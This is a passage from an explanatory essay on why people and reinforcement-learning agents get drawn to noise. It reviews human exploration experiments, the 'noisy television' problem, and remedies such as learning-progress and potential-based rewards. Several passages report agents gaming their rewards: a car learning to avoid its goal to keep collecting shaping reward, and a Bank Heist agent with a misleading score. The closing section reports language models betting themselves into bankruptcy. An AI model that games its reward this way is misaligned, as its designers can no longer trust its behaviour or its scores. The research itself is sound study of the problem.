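where success is the share of correct guesses in the last 15 turns with that family, and progress is the change in that share between the earlier and later turns of the 15. They estimated a and b separately for each person. This model fitted better than models with only one of the two terms, or with neither, for 71% of the test group and 74% of the free group.

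The model can fit people who spent a lot of time on noise because its success and progress terms can make different families more appealing. In the test group, the weight on success rate, a, was negative on average, so a low success rate made a family more appealing, and the random family had the lowest success rate. The progress term only has to improve the model's predictions beyond that, for example by predicting that a player will stay with a family where they have just started to improve. *Intrinsic Rewards in Human Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, which also included an unlearnable activity, likewise found that models combining several motives fitted better than models with just one.

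A better fit doesn't mean that most people sought progress, because b could also be negative. On a scale from −1 to 1, b averaged 0.08 in the free group and 0.06 in the test group, with a standard deviation of about 0.63 in both, so many players must have moved away from families where their success was changing. The model also leaves a lot unexplained, since its average fit is equivalent to giving the family a player chose a probability of about 38% on each turn, compared with 25% for a blind guess.

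Another problem with the measure of progress is that random guessing also registers as progress. Ten and colleagues counted any change in success, up or down, so that a player who began to forget a rule would have a reason to return to it. Someone who guesses at random will show an average change of about 14 percentage points between the earlier and later turns, however long they play. Someone who suddenly works out a rule and stops making mistakes will show a change of about 30 points for a while and then none. A player who sought progress in this sense would therefore prefer the random family to one they had mastered.

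If declines in performance counted as negative learning progress, someone guessing at random would average zero. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) nonetheless use machine learning results to defend counting both improvements and declines as positive. They also call for experiments to test which definition fits people.

Some players' choices depended mainly on progress, and others' mainly on a low success rate. The progress-driven players spent less time on the random family, and 64% of them mastered all three rules, compared with 35% of the others. The difference in time partly follows from how the players were classified, because anyone who keeps choosing the random family will appear to prefer a low success rate. The difference in learning suggests that people who stay with noise learn less. *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, which proposes a way to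 keep artificial agents away from noise, cites this experiment as evidence that people naturally monitor their progress. That description fits the progress-driven players better than the test group as a whole.

### More evidence for and against learning progress

In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022), 55 players chose one of three characters, watched it hide behind a long hedge and guessed where it would reappear. There was no test and no reward. One character stayed around the same spot for long periods but with a lot of random scatter. Another had little scatter but often moved to a new spot, and the third was in between. Players could switch characters at any time, and the game ended once any character had hidden 35 times.

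Here, progress was the previous error minus the current one. Each standard deviation of extra progress lowered the chance that a player would switch characters by roughly 12%. When players did switch, novelty (how little they had seen of a character) mattered more than expected progress. A one standard deviation increase in a character's relative novelty multiplied the odds of choosing it by 2.4, compared with 1.3 for expected progress. The effect of novelty faded as the game went on. Players got better at predicting two of the characters but not the one with the most scatter, which they liked least.

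Poli and colleagues regard this as direct evidence that people seek learning progress, but simpler habits could produce much of the same behavior. A bad guess makes progress negative, so a player who gives up after a bad guess would look like one who leaves when progress stops. The analysis of switching included progress, novelty and time, but not the size of the latest error on its own.

Expected progress has a similar weakness because it is the latest error minus the usual error. If a player usually misses by 10 units and has just missed by 16, expected progress is nearly 6, provided that one miss barely changes the usual error. This is true even for a character that nobody could predict any better, because an unusually bad guess tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

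Earlier studies of adults had found no sign that people follow learning progress. Poli and colleagues describe one from 2014 in which people chose among 64 games and rated how much they had improved. Their ratings were unrelated to what they chose next. Participants moved from easier to harder games and preferred games they hadn't tried. Poli and colleagues respond that people may be poor judges of their own progress. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024), they report that both progress and novelty played a role in the choices of 102 Dutch four-year-olds.

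People can also make progress without visible improvement, as when they try one combination after another on a lock. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, using a game in which 175 students tried to find the recipes for six potions. A potion that needs two of four ingredients in the right order has 12 possible recipes. After six different failures, the usual measure of progress is still zero because the player has never succeeded. But only six recipes remain, so the chance that the next one works has doubled from 1 in 12 to 1 in 6.

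A model based on success and the share of recipes still untried best described about 63% of the players, who tended to favour potions they were close to solving. The model based on ordinary progress best described only about 12%. This counts against the simplest version of the learning-progress theory, but is compatible with the idea that people want to make progress.

The potion game contained no noise, but it suggests how noise could mislead someone. Each failed recipe rules out an option and so brings the player closer to the right one. A gambler who treats losing spins as though they also ruled something out would feel they were making progress, even though the machine's odds never change.

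### A maze with a random region

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, tested a source of noise that offered more novelty than the random monsters or the scattered character. Players moved through a maze of 61 pictures by clicking one of three discs below each picture. Six pictures formed a path to a prize, two were traps that set the player back, and three were the prizes, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. The other 50 made up a random region with no prizes, which players could enter from the fourth picture on the path. Inside the region, one disc always led back to the path, and the other two led to a random picture in the region.

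Players had to reach a prize five times and earned its value each time. Someone who knew the way needed at most six clicks.

The random region would affect a player differently depending on which of three quantities the player sought:

novelty = −log p(picture)

surprise = −log p(picture, given the previous picture and click)

information gain = the divergence between the player's beliefs about the maze before and after the click

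Novelty depends only on how often a picture has appeared. Suppose a player has viewed pictures 300 times, including each of the 50 random ones about four times and the fourth picture on the path 40 times. With base-2 logarithms, a typical random picture has a novelty of 6.2 bits, and the fourth picture has 2.9. The random region stays fairly novel however long the player explores it, because the visits are spread over 50 pictures. But a novelty-seeker would also be drawn to a neglected picture elsewhere in the maze.

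Surprise depends on how predictable each click is. Once a player knows the path, its discs give no surprise, while a random disc always gives about 5.6 bits of surprise. A player who sought only surprise would have no reason to leave the random region.

Players gain less information as they practise, as they do at a slot machine, so a player who sought information would eventually leave, though perhaps not soon. The maze has 101 random discs, each with about 50 possible destinations, so learning the odds for each disc separately would take thousands of clicks. A player who realised that all the random discs work alike could stop much earlier.

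Modirshanechi and colleagues analysed the choices of 57 people. In the first round, before finding a prize, players gradually spent less time in the traps and more in the random region. The researchers had placed a 2-franc prize at the end of the path for 21 players, a 3-franc prize for 19 and a 4-franc prize for 17. In the next four rounds, players who had found smaller prizes searched for longer and spent more of their time in the random region. In an earlier version of the paper, *Even if suboptimal, novelty drives human exploration* (2025), both correlations with prize size are about −0.5. Players who had found the 2-franc prize showed no sign of searching less as the rounds went on, and some who had found the 4-franc prize also kept returning to the random region.

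Not knowing the route doesn't explain this. When players drew a map afterwards, at least 75% of them got each link of the path right, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole path correctly.

Modirshanechi and colleagues then compared four models of the players' clicks. All four included a desire for money, and three of them each added a second desire, for novelty, surprise or information gain. They fitted each model to two-thirds of the players and tested it on the rest. The novelty model did best for most people, followed by the information-gain model. The novelty model predicted more than 40% of clicks correctly in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% by chance.

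They caution that the models, with up to 27 adjustable parameters, are better understood as summaries of the data than as theories of how people think. They also treated learning progress as a kind of information gain and didn't test it separately, so their result doesn't directly contradict those of Ten and Poli.

Other work also suggests that people overvalue what is new. *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* describes an experiment by Samuel Gershman and Yael Niv in which people chose between a familiar option that paid half the time and a new one from a group that had paid only 20% of the time. They chose the new one on more than 40% of trials.

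### Hope for a better prize

Much of the searching in the maze was sensible, because players knew that three prizes existed. Someone who found the 2-franc prize in the first round had four rounds left, so finding the 4-franc prize straight away would have added 8 francs. Once they had tried every disc on the path and in the traps, the random region was the obvious place to look. Modirshanechi and colleagues accept that it made economic sense for these players to keep searching, but think they spent too long in the random region.

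The better prizes were behind the last disc on the path, which led to one about once in 100 million clicks, so the maze resembled a slot machine with a very rare jackpot. The players knew that the prize existed, and they could not have learned from any realistic number of failures that it was out of reach. The hope of winning such a prize can keep people in a noisy place even if they don't like noise.

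The 17 players who had found the 4-franc prize provide a clearer test, because they had no better prize to find. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare their continued exploration to endless scrolling on social media by people who have more rewarding things to do. But extra clicks in the maze carried no penalty, so these players gave up only some time.

The researchers had also excluded four people who took more than three times as many clicks as their group's average in the later rounds, interpreting the extra clicks as a sign of inattention. Three of the four had found the 4-franc prize. If some of the four were absorbed in the maze, the analysis left out the players who would tell us most about compulsion.

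### Knowing that a game can't be learned

In *Task Learnability Modulates Surprise but Not Valence Processing for Reinforcement Learning*, Wurm, Walentowska and colleagues (2021) told people in advance what was random, whereas players in the maze and the monster game had to work it out for themselves. Thirty volunteers repeatedly chose between two pictures and won or lost 2 cents each time. In learning blocks, one picture was usually the better choice, though the odds drifted. In gambling blocks, the program ignored the player's choices and replayed the wins and losses from the previous learning block in the same order, so players won and lost about as often in both kinds of block.

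Wurm and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp and separately examined the reward prediction error's sign (whether the outcome was better or worse than expected) and its size, which they called surprise. A signal at the front and centre of the head distinguished wins from losses equally well in the learning and gambling blocks. A later signal, toward the back of the head, grew with surprise only in the learning blocks.

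People who knew that they couldn't learn from the outcomes apparently stopped tracking how unexpected each outcome was, but still registered whether it was good or bad. The analysis may partly explain this result. In some of the fitted models, players barely updated their expectations while gambling, which makes every outcome about equally surprising and leaves little variation in surprise to compare with brain signals. Players also paid less attention while gambling. When suddenly asked what the last outcome had been, they were right 87% of the time in the gambling blocks, compared with 94% in the learning blocks.

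The players' behaviour changed in the same direction. In the learning blocks, the odds of choosing the same picture again were about 3.8 times as high after a win as after a loss. In the gambling blocks, they were still about 1.25 times as high, although the players knew that repeating a choice couldn't help.

Players also rated their experience on a scale from 0 to 100. Interest fell from 62 in the learning blocks to 41 in the gambling blocks, and self-blame for losses fell from 59 to 20. The credit they gave themselves for wins fell less, from 70 to 58. Winning felt nearly as good in the gambling blocks, and losing felt less bad. A game that people know to be random may therefore be duller than one they can learn, but it can also be easier on them, because they can enjoy the wins without feeling responsible for the losses.

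This helps explain why knowing the odds doesn't necessarily stop a gambler. Telling people that a machine is random may stop them from trying to predict it, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it would weaken their response to a win.

### When people stay with noise

Without a test to prepare for, people gave the random monster family, which repeated the same few kinds of monster, no more than an even share of their turns. They least liked the scattered character, which always reappeared behind the same hedge. But they lingered in the maze's random region, where rarely seen pictures kept turning up. Noise by itself therefore seems to have little appeal, and novelty may account for much of the difference.

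Two changes to the maze could separate attraction to novelty from attraction to surprise. One version would replace the random region with two pictures that appear in random order, which is noisy but soon familiar. Another would show 50 pictures in a fixed order, which becomes predictable but keeps each picture fairly rare. People drawn to novelty should stay longer with the 50 pictures, and people drawn to surprise with the two.

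If novelty is the main attraction, these results are more relevant to social media feeds than to slot machines. A feed can show something new with every swipe, but a slot machine reuses a small set of symbols that heavy players have seen thousands of times.

People also stayed with noise when they thought persisting might help them on a coming test or win them a better prize. They were more willing to leave when they stopped improving and had something else to try. Too much uncertainty may also drive them away. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* found that people tend to avoid uncertain options when overall uncertainty is high.

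Compulsion is harder to study in laboratory experiments like these. The monster game took up to an hour and paid a dollar, and Wurm's volunteers left with an average bonus of about €2. Nobody risked their own savings, and none of the four experiments set out to recruit people with gambling problems. The researchers also didn't report whether anyone kept playing after they wanted to stop, which would be the most relevant evidence. A mild preference in an hour-long game could grow stronger over months of play, or it could wear off with the novelty.

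The experiments are more useful for testing whether slot machines exploit a general human taste for randomness. Such a taste should show up in ordinary people within an hour, even when the noise is free. Ten's free players and Poli's players showed no sign of it, so slot machines probably depend much more on money or the hope of winning it.

Researchers could make the maze more like gambling by charging a small fee for every click in the random region. They could recruit heavy machine gamblers and people who rarely gamble, let them find the 4-franc prize, and tell them that no better prize exists. Anyone who kept paying to explore would be giving up money with nothing to win, much as the rats gave up food when they kept choosing the option that brought them less of it.

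## Curious artificial agents and the noisy television

Researchers choose what motivates an artificial agent by writing its reward, whereas they can only infer what draws a volunteer back to a random region of a maze. Many have rewarded agents for surprise, and these agents have become stuck on noise far more completely than the people who clicked through random pictures did.

### Curiosity as a reward

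In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and repeats those that earn it reward. It learns little when rewards are rare. An agent that has to cross nine rooms before it earns anything may never reach the goal by chance, and until it does, it gets no feedback on which moves are good. Engineers therefore often add an intrinsic reward, which the agent calculates for itself.

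For the kind called curiosity, the agent also has a model that predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action. The reward is the model's error:

reward = |actual observation − predicted observation|²

The model trains on the same observations, so a place stops paying once the model can predict it, and the agent moves on.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, ran agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments. Two versions of the agent outscored random play in 70% and 75% of the Atari games, although neither was rewarded for scoring points. In *Breakout*, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, each hit leaves a less familiar pattern of bricks. Losing the last life restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times, so the agent learned to stay alive. When curious agents controlled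 both paddles in *Pong*, their rallies grew so long that they broke the software running the game. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works well in games because designers lead players from one new thing to the next.

In 1991, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an artificial agent for its prediction errors. That same year, he pointed out that such an agent can get stuck on something it can never predict. He suggested instead rewarding the agent for reducing its errors over time, which is known as learning progress.

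### A television with a channel button

Burda and colleagues built a version of this trap in a virtual maze of nine rooms, where the agent started in the room furthest from the goal. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after much longer training.

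A curious agent is more likely to get stuck watching a noisy television if the agent can change the picture by pressing a button. One version of the agent measured its prediction errors only on image features that help identify its own last action. This should filter out a screen that flickers by itself, but not one that responds to the agent's button presses, as a slot machine responds to a gambler's.

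A better model of the world wouldn't stop the agent from seeking noise. Burda and colleagues point out that even a perfect model leaves an average error equal to the randomness of the source, so the agent will look for the most random source it can find. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove a stronger result for an imaginary machine with an alarm that rings once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. Inspection reveals at once whether the alarm will ever ring, which is the only open question in the agent's world, but switches off a display. Play keeps the display on, showing random digits and colours whose odds the agent already knows, so it learns nothing from watching them. An agent that maximises surprise always chooses play, however much weight it gives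 to the future.

A game can contain a noisy television without a programmer adding one. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, found one in the Atari game *Bank Heist*, in which the player drives a getaway car through a maze, robs banks and avoids the police. The banks move to random places whenever the car leaves the maze and comes back. A curious agent learned to drive in and out of the maze repeatedly while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also couldn't predict. Its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but it saw less and less of the maze, so the score was a misleading measure of its exploration.

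### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues proposed estimating how much of the error is irreducible and paying only for the rest. Their model produces two numbers for each part of the next observation, a prediction and an estimate σ² of the squared error to expect. In its simplest form, training minimises

error² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

A larger σ² shrinks the first term but raises the second. For a random source, the best value of σ² is therefore the average squared error that remains after learning. The agent's reward is

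reward = error² − ησ²

where η sets how much of the estimated noise to subtract. On the imaginary slot machine that costs 1 a play, σ² should settle at 7.29. With η at 1, a beginner whose squared error averages 8.10 would earn 0.81 per play, and this would fall to zero as the beginner learned the odds. With η at 2, which the researchers used in two of their games, the average would settle at −7.29 and the agent would have a reason to stay away.

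Tests of the method included small mazes of four and six rooms, where one action filled about half of the agent's next view with random values. Ordinary curious agents visited far fewer places when that action was available, while the new agents were almost unaffected. In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, an extra action replaced the next frame with unrelated pictures. Two established methods did better than the new one in the normal games but worse once the pictures were available. One of them, random network distillation, rewards the agent for observations unlike those it has seen before. Agents using it can move on from some noisy televisions, but they still got stuck when the supply of new pictures was large enough. Novelty had a similar effect on people in the maze with the random region.

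In *Bank Heist*, the method led the car to more of the maze and to a lower score.

The subtraction depends on an accurate estimate of σ². If a beginner's estimate settles at 8.10 before the prediction improves, it includes the learnable 0.81 as well as the noise, and subtracting it leaves no reward for learning. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee a clean separation between learnable error and noise.

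A newer version of the idea, *Curiosity-Critic*, trains a second network to predict the error that remains just after the model learns from an observation. The reward is the current error minus this prediction. The test used a grid in which half the cells always show the same pattern and the other half show random pixels. The table gives results after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs. An untrained model has an error of about 7.1 on the learnable cells.

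| Reward | Late steps spent in the learnable half | Final error on learnable cells |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | about 0% | 7.11 |
| Improvement from one update | 32% | 2.94 |
| None (random moves) | 43% | 2.35 |
| Error minus predicted remaining error | 71% | 1.86 |

With surprise as the reward, the model learned essentially nothing about the learnable half of the grid. An agent rewarded for improvement did worse than one that moved at random. Random movement is a strong baseline here, because the grid has no walls and the agent starts next to the learnable half, but the result is still striking.

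### Rewarding improvement

That agent's reward compared the model's error on an observation just before and just after training on it. Any model that moves toward its latest observation will then predict that observation better, whether or not it has learned anything. Suppose a model predicts coin tosses, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, and moves its prediction a tenth of the way toward each result. Its error averages 0.5 before an update and 0.45 after, so it earns an average of 0.05 per toss forever while getting no better at predicting the next one. The researchers also set negative rewards to zero, so unlucky updates couldn't cancel lucky ones.

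Learning Progress Monitoring, the method proposed in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, avoids this by comparing the model with its own past record. It works in repeated cycles:

1. The agent acts, and the current model predicts each new observation.
2. The agent stores the logarithm of each squared error in a queue of fixed length.
3. At the end of the cycle, the model trains on the observations collected so far. A second network trains on the queue, so that it can estimate how large an error the previous model would typically have made in a given situation.
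4. In the next cycle, the reward for each observation is that estimate minus the new model's log error.

For noise, the old and new errors are about the same on average, so the reward averages about zero. Under simplifying assumptions, including normally distributed noise, the reward is zero only when the information gain is zero. The proof relies on the average past error, which is why the method has a second network. If the past error came from a single version of the model, the reward could be negative even when the agent had learned something.

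In a first test, one image of a handwritten digit always led to itself and another led to a random digit. With the new method, rewards for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. Mavor-Parker's method took about 400 steps and gave larger rewards for the random digits in the meantime. In a three-room virtual maze with 2,176 places to visit, the new method reached 1,434 when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when standing still brought up a random picture. No other method reached more places in either noisy condition, although one reached slightly more in the maze without noise.

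In a driving task, this robust method seemed to explore somewhat less than its rivals without noise, but to lose much less coverage when noise was added. Without noise, the agent covered 77% of the possible positions and speeds, while four rival methods covered between 82% and 91%. When the agent could also call up random observations, its coverage fell only to 67%, while one rival's fell from 91% to 13%. The next best method covered 61%, a difference too small to be conclusive with five runs each.

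Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, object to measuring progress by changes in error. A neural network's error can stay flat for a long time and then drop suddenly, or rise before it falls, so an agent that judges progress by error would leave just before the error drops. Their reward instead depends on how each observation pushes the network's parameters during training. Noise pushes them in inconsistent directions, which cancel in a running average, while learnable structure keeps pushing them the same way. The reward measures how strongly a new push acts on the parameters that have been changing consistently.

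One test used groups of images with 0%, 50%, 67% and 75% random noise in the labels. Ordinary curiosity favoured the noisiest groups, whereas the alternative measure gave all four about equal time. The alternative therefore removed the preference for noise but didn't make the agent avoid it. In a separate test, it didn't help the network learn faster than picking images at random.

At least one new method does not need an explicit remedy for noise. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) bases its agent's reward on a learned representation of how situations follow one another in time, and the agent covered all of a 256-by-256 grid that included a noisy region.

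### Three channels

Noise can keep a curious agent occupied, and so can a learnable pattern that changes as soon as the agent has learned it. Suppose an agent can watch three channels, each showing one binary digit at a time. The first shows the results of tossing a coin that the agent knows is fair. The second repeats the same ten random digits. The third also repeats ten digits, but once the agent has predicted a full run perfectly, a light comes on and ten new random digits replace them.

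An ideal learner with a perfect memory gets 10 bits of surprise from the first run of a pattern and none from the second. Ten coin tosses give it 10 bits every time. If the error in a run is its total surprise, and progress is the drop in error from one run to the next, these definitions alone determine how much reward each kind of agent gets in 100 runs.

| Agent rewarded for | Fair coin | Fixed pattern | Pattern replaced once mastered |
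|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 1,000 | 10 | 500 |
| Signed progress | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Progress counted only when positive | 0 | 10 | 500 |
| Absolute progress | 0 | 10 | 990 |
| Information gain about the pattern | 0 | 10 | 500 |

The fixed pattern pays every agent once and then stops. Only the surprise-seeker stays with the coin. The replaced pattern keeps paying every agent except the one rewarded for signed progress, and the reason is a simple sum. If E₁ is the error in the first run and Eₙ the error in the last, then

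(E₁ − E₂) + (E₂ − E₃) + … + (Eₙ₋₁ − Eₙ) = E₁ − Eₙ

Every error between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so the total is the first error minus the last. The last error can't be less than zero, so the total can never exceed the first. On the third channel the errors go 10, 0, 10, 0 and so on, so each new pattern takes away the 10 that the agent earned by learning the old one. The same cancellation made the errors in every losing spin of the three-reel slot machine add up to −1.

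If only positive progress counts, rises in error no longer subtract from the total reward, and the 50 falls add up to 500. If the reward is the absolute value of progress, the 49 rises add to the total too. An agent with either reward could stay on the third channel forever, like a player of an idle game that never runs out of upgrades.

Information gain is limited in a world that doesn't change, because an agent can't learn more than it was initially unsure about. In the alarm example, the agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty, and Viteri and colleagues prove that it eventually gains 2 bits whatever it does. The third channel has no such limit because every replacement creates another 10 bits of uncertainty.

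Rewarding an agent for every change in its beliefs can mislead it even when its world stays the same. Viteri and colleagues give an example with 16 equally likely worlds, distinguished by four unknown bits. One option reveals all four bits at once. Another reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. Suppose the reward is the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities. Learning all four bits at once raises the true world's probability by 15/16 and lowers the others by a total of 15/16, for a reward of 1.875. Each single bit halves the number of possible worlds and gives a reward of 1, so the second option gives 3, even though the agent learns less from it. Information gain ranks the options correctly, with 4 bits for the first and 3 for the second.

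### How a signed reward can still fail

Signed progress protects an agent only if the agent loses reward when its error rises, and that depends on how the programmer measures progress. If the reward only compares errors just before and after an update, as in the grid experiment, it misses the jump in error when the third channel changes its pattern, because the channel's change, not the update, caused it. The agent would then receive a reward of 500, the same as if progress counted only when positive. Subtracting an estimate of the error that learning can't remove, as *Curiosity-Critic* does, wouldn't help either, because each new pattern is fully learnable and leaves no such error to subtract.

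Learning Progress Monitoring does better here because it compares new errors with a record of old ones and should produce a negative reward when the pattern changes. But it uses the logarithm of the error, which has no lower limit. If a model of a fixed pattern kept halving its squared error, from 0.1 to 0.05 to 0.025, the agent would receive a reward of log 2, or about 0.69, each time. In principle, it could go on forever making its predictions more exact than anyone needs. In practice, a network eventually stops improving, and the reward did fall to zero in the test with handwritten digits.

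Absolute progress can also reward an agent for predicting the coin if the agent guesses heads or tails and counts its mistakes. The count changes from run to run by luck alone, as it did for people guessing about the random monsters, so 100 runs of ten guesses would give a total reward of about 174 on average.

Experiments have confirmed only part of this. Surprise-seeking agents were drawn to noise in the maze with the television, in the grid, in modified Atari games and in unmodified *Bank Heist*. In the grid experiment, an agent rewarded for one-step improvement spent most of its time on noise. The results for the third channel, the endless polishing of a fixed pattern and the preference for three bits over four come only from the derivation. None of the experiments described here replaced a pattern each time an agent mastered it.

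### Rewards that cancel on a round trip

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell used the same cancellation in 1999 to solve a more general problem. Programmers often add extra rewards to guide an agent toward its goal, and the agent may then collect the extra rewards over and over instead of reaching the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell assigned each state s a number φ(s), called its potential, and made the extra reward for moving from s to s′

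γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where γ is the discount on future rewards. They proved that adding a reward of this form never changes which behaviour is best. An agent that goes round in a circle ends at the potential where it started and has nothing to show for the trip.

Signed learning progress has this form if the potential is minus the error and there is no discounting. With discounting, plain signed progress lacks the extra γ, which changes the totals. If γ is 0.9 per run, its total discounted reward is 10 on the fixed pattern and 5.3 on the replaced one, because each new pattern brings a penalty before the agent earns the reward for learning it. Including the γ makes both totals exactly 10.

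An agent's prediction error depends on its whole history, not just its current state, so the original theorem doesn't quite apply. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) extended the theorem in *BAMDP Shaping* to potentials that depend on that history. They also proved the converse, that any extra reward without this form will mislead the agent in some task.

They point out that information gain has the right form, without discounting, if it is defined as the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. In a fixed world, this equals the Kullback–Leibler measure on average. The two measures differ on the third channel, where entropy goes back up by 10 bits whenever the pattern changes. The entropy measure then subtracts the reward it gave earlier, which the Kullback–Leibler measure can't do because it is never negative.

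Lidayan and colleagues show the difference a potential makes in a standard problem where a car in a valley must roll back and forth to build up enough speed to reach a flag on the hill. They first rewarded the car for its distance from the bottom of the valley. It learned to avoid the flag, because reaching it would have ended the extra reward. They then rewarded the car for exceeding its own record distance, which it can do only a limited number of times. That car learned to reach the flag sooner than one with no extra reward.

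A similar rule for curiosity would reward the agent only when its model beats its best accuracy so far on a fixed set of observations. Watching the noisy television couldn't keep raising that best accuracy. Lidayan and colleagues propose combining this rule with a potential for unfamiliar places, and prove that neither part can permanently distract an agent from its real task.

However, a reward that adds up to the same total whatever the agent does gives it no lasting reason to explore. In the alarm example, an agent that adds up its information gain without discounting is indifferent between learning the answer at once and waiting forever in case the alarm rings. Such a reward can only speed up an agent that already has another goal.

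### Forgetting and relearning

Forgetting can have the same effect as the third channel. Neural networks often lose one skill while they learn another. Suppose an agent has two fixed patterns to watch but can remember only one at a time. Whenever it switches, it has to relearn ten digits it once knew. Its errors go 10, 0, 10, 0, as on the third channel, so the last column of the table still applies. An agent rewarded for absolute progress could alternate between the two patterns forever, and a better memory would reduce its reward.

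This is awkward, because forgetting is also one of the main reasons for using absolute progress. Chartouny and colleagues argue that an agent should focus more on a task when its errors on that task rise, either because the task has changed or because the agent is losing the skill. Signed progress instead makes the agent avoid whatever has become unpredictable, so a robot that could no longer open doors would have a reason to avoid them.

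Chartouny and colleagues add that people respond to rising errors by exploring. In an experiment by Anne Collins and Etienne Koechlin, exploratory choices rose from 5% to 40% within three or four trials of a change in the task, then slowly fell back to 5%. Chartouny and colleagues also cite a study of mental arithmetic in which absolute progress predicted people's behaviour better than signed progress did. These findings support the idea that people explore more for a while after a change, but they don't show that people would keep returning to something that changed every time they mastered it.

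The case for absolute progress is good when changes are rare and the agent doesn't cause them, because the agent can then recover a useful lost skill with some practice. The case is much weaker when the changes never stop, or when the agent can cause them by neglecting what it knows.

*Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) comes closest to testing agents on all three channels. Its agents had to keep several predictions accurate but could observe only one target at a time. One target was constant, one drifted, and two varied randomly around a fixed average. The right policy was to watch the drifting target most, since only it had anything new to learn. Rewards that required improvement could worsen behaviour on changing targets like this one, and several did poorly.

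The paper favours rewarding the agent for how much its prediction changes, and having it lower its learning rate when its predictions keep switching between too high and too low. In a sample run, the learning rate dropped on the two noisy targets and stayed high on the drifting one. Lowering the rate also fixes the earlier problem with coin tosses, where the agent earned 0.05 per toss only because its learning rate never fell.

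Such an agent would probably stay at the third channel too. Staying was correct with the drifting target, because the task was to keep every prediction up to date, but on the third channel each pattern becomes useless as soon as it changes. None of the rewards in the table distinguishes these cases, since they measure how much an agent learns and not what it can do with the knowledge. Lidayan and colleagues define the value of information as the increase in future reward it makes possible, which would be zero for both the television and the third channel. But an agent can calculate that value only if it already has a good idea of which tasks it will face, and programmers usually use curiosity when it doesn't.

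## Language models at a slot machine

Curious agents can get stuck in front of a noisy television, but an agent that seeks only ordinary reward can also learn a preference that harms it in the long run. In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) looked for such a preference in the computer game *Snake*.

### A snake offered a drug

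The player steers a constantly moving snake around a grid to eat seeds. Each seed makes the snake one cell longer, and the game ends when the snake hits a wall or itself. Behzadan and colleagues added a "drug" that earned k times as much as a seed but made the snake u cells longer. If k is smaller than u, drugs give less reward per cell of growth than seeds. With k at 6 and u at 8, a snake that filled the grid's 60 free cells by eating only drugs would earn the reward of 45 seeds, compared with 60 if it ate only seeds.

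The agent used Q-learning, a kind of temporal-difference learning that keeps an estimate Q of the value of each action in each situation. After a move, the error is

δ = r + γ max Q(next) − Q

where γ is again the discount and max Q(next) is the value of the best action in the new situation. The drug's reward counts immediately as part of r. The harm from being longer comes later, and its effect on the estimate has to work its way back one move at a time. Discounting also shrinks it. With γ at 0.9, as in the experiment, a loss 20 moves away counts for only 12% of its size.

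Behzadan and colleagues call the agent addicted if it prefers the drug even though the drug leaves it in a worse position. If a seed is worth 1, this requires

k − 1 > γ(V after seed − V after drug)

so the extra reward now must outweigh the discounted loss later. To guarantee this, they replaced the later loss with an upper limit of 60, which gives (k − 1)/γ > 60. They report that k = 6 meets this condition, but 5/0.9 is only about 5.6. It would take a k above 55, and because u must be larger still, one drug would nearly fill the grid. Addiction could still occur at k = 6, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

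The experiment doesn't clearly show that the drug made the snakes addicted. Snakes trained with the drug scored lower than snakes trained with a worthless version of it. They also ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but that difference was not significant. The drug also makes the game harder, because a snake that runs into one by accident grows by up to eight cells. Behzadan and colleagues based their work on Redish's model of drug addiction, in which the prediction error can never reach zero. Their own drug is a large reward with a delayed harm, so its prediction error can shrink as the agent learns.

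### Six models with $100 each

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025, revised for the NeurIPS conference in 2026), Lee, Shin and colleagues gave six language models $100 and a simulated slot machine. Each bet had a 30% chance of winning and a win paid three times the stake, so the models lost an average of 10 cents per dollar bet and the best choice was to stop immediately. Every bet was $10 in half the games, while in the rest the model could bet anything from $5 to $100.

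Each model played 1,600 games under each rule, with 32 versions of the prompt. The versions used different combinations of up to five additions: an instruction to set a target, an instruction to maximise reward, a hint about hidden patterns, the size of the payout and the chance of winning.

| Model | Bankrupt, $10 bets | Bankrupt, free choice | Never bet, $10 bets | Bets per game, $10 bets | Bets per game, free choice |
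|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | 37.8% | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | 26.1% | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 15.2% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 4.1% | 5.1 | 27.5 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 0.6% | 9.0 | 28.5 |
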